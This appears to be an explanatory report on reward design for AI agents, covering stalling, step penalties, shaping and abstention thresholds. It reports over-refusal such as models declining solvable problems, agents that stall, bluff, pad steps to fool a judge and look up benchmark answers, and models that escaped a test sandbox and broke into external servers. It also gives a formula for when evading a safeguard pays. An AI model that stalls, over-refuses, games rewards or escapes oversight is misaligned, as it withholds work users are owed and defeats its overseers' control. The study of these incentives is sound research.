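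Timeout rates can help reveal stalling if developers break them down by task difficulty and compare them across training. More timeouts on hard tasks could simply mean that those tasks take longer. A rise over the course of training is more suspicious when task difficulty stays fixed, especially if the agent used to fail those tasks before time ran out.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers also check for easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be impossible, and for hard tasks that agents pass unexpectedly often, which may contain a shortcut. An idle agent's passes would stand out if they included tasks that capable agents find difficult.

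Numbers alone can't always distinguish a justified refusal from an empty one, so someone also has to read the transcripts. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to score the agent's process as well as the outcome. For the forbidden refund, a grader could require the agent to look up the booking before declining and to give the customer the correct reason. The grader should also accept other valid ways of finding the same information.

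Transcripts can also show that an agent reached the right result improperly. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity, because the caller volunteered a booking number. The database would match the target, even though someone who had guessed the number could have obtained the same change. To find such cases, they use a language model to check whole conversations against rules on identity checks, unauthorized changes, transaction amounts and attempts to get around the policy.

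Model judges also make mistakes. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge also accepts some empty replies, so developers who use a model to evaluate transcripts should test it on blank ones.

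## Making delay costly without punishing caution

Designers can discourage stalling by penalizing an agent for delaying or giving up, or by rewarding it for progress. Each remedy changes the rewards for trying and for stopping, so each can replace stalling with a different failure. An agent penalized for every step may quit early or skip useful checks, and an agent that gets no reward for stopping may bypass a safeguard to finish.

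### A flat cost for every step

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent succeeds half the time. With a cost of 0.03 per step, an attempt returns on average

0.5 − 20 × 0.03 = −0.1

Quitting immediately returns 0, so an attempt is better than quitting only if the penalty per step is less than 0.025. A larger penalty, though meant to stop the agent from wasting time, teaches it not to start.

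The charge has raised the indifference point from 0 to 0.6, and the increase grows with the length of the task. At the same charge per step, a 5-step task is worth starting if the chance of success is above 15%. A 40-step task incurs a total charge of 1.2, so it isn't worth starting even when success is certain. An agent trained on tasks of mixed length may therefore abandon the longest ones first.

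Comparing rollouts within a group can make this worse on hard tasks. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 2, 10, 20 and 20 steps. Without a step penalty, their rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change. With a penalty of 0.03 per step, the rewards are −0.06, −0.30, −0.60 and −0.60. The attempt that gave up soonest then has an advantage of +0.33, so the update favours it.

A step penalty also discourages checking. Suppose a coding agent can spend three steps running tests before it submits a patch, which raises its chance of success from 90% to 95%. The extra steps incur a penalty of 0.09, but the tests add only 0.05 to the expected reward, so the agent does better by submitting unchecked work. If a faulty patch carried a penalty of 4, the same tests would add 0.25. A designer who penalizes steps may therefore have to penalize errors too, and a heavy error penalty is itself a common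 cause of idling.

Step penalties work best when the agent can end them only by finishing the task, as in Jena and colleagues' simplest grid world. The Stanford network that repaired Python programs could quit at any time, but it also did well with a penalty for computing, probably because its short episodes kept the penalty small compared with the reward for a repair.

### Rewarding progress

A designer can instead add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The Stanford project shows the risk, because the networks that earned small rewards for careful checking ended up solving nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward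 of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every ending to 0, the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does. All policies gain or lose the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without knowledge of the environment, no other form of extra reward for moves between states can guarantee this.

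Suppose a robot must cross three rooms with potentials of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and there is no discounting. Each move to the next room earns 0.3 and each move back loses 0.3, so pacing between rooms earns nothing overall. If the robot instead got a plain bonus of 0.3 for every forward move, with no penalty for moving back, it could collect reward indefinitely by pacing. Without the rule about endings, a robot that ran out of time in the third room could keep its 0.6, so it would gain reward by walking there and waiting.

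Potential-based shaping can help an agent escape a local optimum, because the agent learns that some moves bring it closer to the goal even if it never gets there. But shaping can't make trying the better choice when idling is optimal under the original reward. In the earlier example where failure returns −100, an agent that succeeds half the time has an expected return 40 lower from trying than from idling. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the gap stays at 40.

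The method would have no effect for many language models. If the training algorithm adds up each rollout's rewards without discounting and subtracts the average of other rollouts of the same task, the extra −Φ(first state) is the same in every rollout and cancels out. The method helps only when the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately.

### The price of not answering

For questions, a designer can choose the confidence at which a model should answer and work out the penalty from that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability c, answering pays when

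c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t.

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline.

Most tests set t to 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. If a wrong answer loses no points and declining earns none, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Developers who train or select models by such scores discourage abstention, even when users would want it.

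In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and in one version supplied documents from a search. When a right answer earned 1 and everything else −1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost stopped declining to answer. Their main method gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tried other rewards for declining. If that reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2.

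| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues describe the abstention in the last row as excessive. Compared with a reward of 0 for abstaining, a reward of 0.5 removed wrong answers on 3.6% of the questions and right answers on 6.1%, so about 63% of the removed answers were right. This figure is rough because it compares two separately trained models. An ideal agent would make much the same trade, since raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 means giving up answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. The model looks too cautious only if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good.

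R-Tuning, a method in the comparison that doesn't use rewards, produced a clearer case of over-abstention. It samples 256 responses to each training question and teaches the model to say "I don't know" when none is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%. The training questions were factual, so the model had learned to decline even math problems it could solve. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

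Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for declining questions it could not answer before training. This lowered the average score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, from 25.6% to 23.2%. They suggest that the list of unanswerable questions went out of date as the model learned.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that the three-level reward fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for declining of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts at the same question that succeeded. An attempt is worth 2p − 1 on average, so declining is still the better choice only when p is below 0.5, but the difference between the two choices doubles. When p is 0.7, answering beats declining by 0.8 instead of 0.4. This may speed up learning, but a designer who wants a different threshold has to change the penalty for errors or add a constant to the reward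 for declining.

Abstention can also save time on long problems. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a fixed reward of 0.3 makes it worth continuing only while the chance of success is above 30%. The model can therefore abandon a hopeless attempt early without the training penalizing every step. But if the reward for stopping is too high, the model will abandon problems it would often have solved.

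### Penalties that run ahead of skill

A penalty can suit the designer's goal and still be too high for the model's current ability. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so always answering would break even at a penalty of 2.34 (0.701/0.299). They tried two penalties below that level and two above it.

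| Penalty | Threshold | Declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 99% or more |

At a penalty of 2.9, answering lost points on average at first. The model kept answering, and within 40 steps it was right more than 75% of the time, so answering gained points on average. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight tries before training, and 1% of the others. At a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy rose only to 77–80%, short of the 90% it needed, before it stopped answering. It ended up declining even problems it had solved in all eight tries.

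Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between getting better at a task and giving it up. They tested the idea on logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. Claiming that it follows earned a small reward with no proof needed. Claiming that it doesn't follow earned a larger reward, but only if the model gave a valid proof. The experiments concern puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow, so the small reward is for a wrong answer.

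The researchers set the larger reward so that proving earned 95% as much, on average, as bluffing. In all four runs the model drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, giving the right verdict on 68–85% of these puzzles. In four other runs, they rewarded the same verdict at random, as often as the model's proofs had been valid before training. The expected reward was the same at the start, but all four runs collapsed into bluffing. The first four had recovered because the model could earn more by improving its proofs, which the random rewards made impossible.

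This suggests training first with rewards that clearly favour trying, then cutting them once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov did this on harder puzzles, lowering the rewards to a level at which proving was worth 92% as much as bluffing for the original model. The share of correct verdicts stayed at 67% or above in all three runs, while models trained at that level from the start ended at 47% or below. The result supports the growing collision penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed for driving.

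Another way to keep the model practising is to leave the threshold out of training and have the model state its confidence, as in the repair from *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. However, the score for the stated confidence can reward careless answers. A common choice is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 has an expected score of 0.76. If it answers carelessly, is right 10% of the time and reports 0.1, its expected score rises to 0.91.

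The model can therefore gain by getting worse and reporting it. A separate reward of more than 1 for right answers removes this incentive. The experiments used a reward of 2, which gives the careful model an expected score of 1.56 and the careless one 1.11.

### Stating the price in the prompt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. One model could then serve users with different tolerances for error, if it follows the threshold it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tests used an equivalent scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 points for a wrong answer.

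The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

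The models might have lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon supplied one. He gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models scored 0.037, so they evidently weren't applying the rule even when they had the numbers it required.

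Moon also describes an earlier test in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. Developers would learn more by varying the threshold and checking whether the model declines more often as it rises, and whether it declines the questions it would have got wrong.

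Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on two thresholds didn't consistently follow others. A version trained on four answered less as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had set in advance. Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon calibrated the model's confidence on one set of questions and applied that calibration to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

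### Penalties for particular kinds of delay

A designer can also penalize specific signs of stalling and leave other delays free. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images, with limits that rose from 25 to 75 turns of tool use. A language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. An unsuccessful rollout lost 0.10 for each of these:

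- stopping after fewer than three tool calls
- using up the token allowance for a turn without calling a tool
- repeating stock phrases that indicate stalled reasoning

The agent lost 0.10 for repeated searches even when its answer was right. It gained 0.10 for a fully correct answer if the system hadn't had to force it to use a tool.

These rules avoid some of the faults of a flat per-step penalty. An agent that finds the answer after one search can stop without a penalty, and an agent that needs 60 different searches isn't penalized for each one. But Tai and colleagues stop the total from falling below 0. A partly correct answer worth 0.3 drops to 0.2 if the agent gave up early, while a worthless answer stays at 0 whether the agent searched for an hour or quit at once. If every rollout in a group scores 0, there is no update, so the penalties don't discourage stalling on the hardest tasks.

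Letting the reward fall to −0.10 would solve this by making an honest failure earn more reward than an idle one. It would also penalize an agent for stopping when a question has no answer, unless the designers exempted such questions.

*Long-MDR* tests other parts of the training recipe but not the penalties, so their effect is unknown. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. Unsuccessful rollouts used more calls than successful ones throughout, so the agent failed more often after a long search than by giving up early.

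In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such penalties. Their coding agents earned 1 or −1 for the final result and a smaller reward for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug. A language model judged parts of each stage, and agents could mislead it by running the same test several times. To prevent this, the researchers penalized steps that did nothing useful: commands that only wait or print fixed text, the third identical command in a row, and commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed.

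A step that breaks no rule earns no extra reward, because otherwise an agent could collect reward by adding harmless steps. The final result still affects the reward, so an agent can't do well by taking no steps, which was possible in Li and Shi's penalty-only training.

A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 30 steps with these penalties solved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 49.4% when trained without them and 44.0% before training. The agent trained without the penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. With the penalties, this repetition almost disappeared. The rewards for stages had created an incentive to pad the work, and the penalties removed that incentive.

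The published formula penalizes an offending step only if its reward is above −1, in which case it lowers the reward to −1.

| Rollout | Stage | Ordinary step | Useless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A useless step in a successful rollout loses up to 2.5 points, while one in a failed stage of a failed rollout loses nothing. This discourages padding in good work but is a weak remedy for an agent that stalls because it is failing. (The agent receives these rewards only on tasks where none or at least 75% of its attempts succeed. On other tasks only the final result counts.)

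Some justified delays also break the rules. An agent that starts a server may need to wait before testing it, though it can avoid the penalty for waiting by putting the wait and the test in one command. An agent that suspects a test is unreliable has reason to run it again, but the rule against repetition could discourage it from doing so.

### Telling caution from stalling

Refusing, waiting and checking are right in some tasks and wrong in others, so training needs matched pairs of tasks, just as testing does. The refundable and non-refundable tickets described earlier are one such pair.

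Suppose a pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should stop, each worth 1 point. An agent that always acts gets half the points, and so does one that always stops. If the agent gets credit only for handling both tasks correctly, both habits score 0. An agent that acts at random with probability a handles both correctly with probability a(1 − a), which is never more than 25%. In training, however, a weak agent would rarely get the joint credit, so in many groups every rollout would score 0 and the group would produce no update. Separate credit may work better for training and joint credit for testing.

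The two tasks should differ in a fact the agent has to find. Bottman and Oblomkov made each unprovable puzzle by changing one condition in one rule of a provable puzzle, which did not change the puzzle's length or number of rules. They built a similar set from short Python programs, pairing each faulty program with the correct version it came from. A model could call a program correct for a guaranteed reward of 0.3, or call it buggy and earn more if it supplied an input on which the program failed.

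The experiment shows why both halves of a pair need to be measured. Before reinforcement learning, the two models tested called 80% and 74% of the correct programs correct. When finding a bug was worth twice the guaranteed reward on average, those rates were about the same after training. When it was worth three times the guaranteed reward, they fell to 45% and 52%, even though calling a correct program buggy earned nothing. The incentive to report bugs in faulty programs had also led the models to report them in correct ones, much as penalties on hard questions can stop a model from answering easy ones. A developer who tested only faulty programs would have missed this, since a model that calls every program buggy gets a perfect score on them.

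Designers can also score a delay by how much it improved the outcome. In a simulated environment, they can save the state just before the agent pauses, run the agent from there several times without the pause, and compare the results with those it gets after pausing. If a check raises the success rate from 60% to 90% and success is worth 1, the check is worth 0.3, so it remains worthwhile under any delay penalty smaller than 0.3. If the success rate stays at 60%, the agent was stalling, even if it looked careful.

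The comparison needs many examples of the same kind of check. A test that catches a serious fault in one patch out of ten will seem useless on the other nine, and an agent that loses reward each of those times may learn to stop testing. Running extra rollouts also takes a lot of compute, and designers can't do it with live users because they can't restart those conversations.

### When finishing pays more than stopping

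An agent can also act without permission or work around a safeguard because finished tasks earn more. Suppose a safeguard blocks a task. Getting around it earns 1 if nobody notices and −L if someone does, while stopping to report the block earns v. If d is the chance of being caught, getting around the safeguard pays when

1 − d(1 + L) > v

To deter the agent, the chance of detection must therefore be at least (1 − v)/(1 + L). With L at 4, the required chance depends on what stopping earns:

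| Reward for stopping | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| −0.5, a penalty for unfinished work | 30% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.8, credit for reporting the block | 4% |

A penalty for unfinished work thus makes bypassing the safeguard more attractive unless monitoring also improves. Credit for stopping makes bypassing less attractive, but the grading must distinguish tasks that are really blocked from those that aren't. Otherwise an agent could earn 0.8 by reporting a block on any task, and attempting an ordinary task would earn more on average only if the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. Pairing each blocked task with an open one makes false reports easy to detect.

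In July 2026, OpenAI reported a severe case of agents bypassing limits. During a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, two of its models spent much of their effort escaping the isolated test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and accessed the solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyberattack tasks for this evaluation, which may have contributed, but confirming that would require comparing them with the same models at their usual settings.

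*Long-MDR* gives a milder example from a training record. The agent had to count the life rings beside a hotel pool in a photograph. After about 30 unsuccessful searches and other tool calls, it began looking for the answer on a public benchmark's web pages. It answered correctly after 75 tool calls. The penalties for stalling did not cover this shortcut, and the reward depended mainly on the final answer. Coding agents in the ETH Zurich test described earlier likewise often changed code that someone had already fixed.

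Discouraging a model from declining questions can make it give more wrong answers. When Wei and colleagues lowered the reward for declining from 0.5 to −0.5, the model declined 15.4% of questions instead of 33.7%, but wrong answers rose from 15.8% to 26.9%. Training can also improve this trade-off. Compared with the untrained model, the one trained with a reward of 0 for declining gave fewer than half as many wrong answers and also more right ones. It had become better at answering and at recognizing what it didn't know, which a change in how readily it declined couldn't achieve alone.

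These results concern wrong answers, which are only a rough stand-in for unauthorized actions. Li and Shi's experiments are a closer match, because their agents had rules to follow while completing a task. Once the agent in their protected-file task had seen how to request permission, it could follow the rules and still finish the task, so it no longer had to choose between stopping and breaking them.
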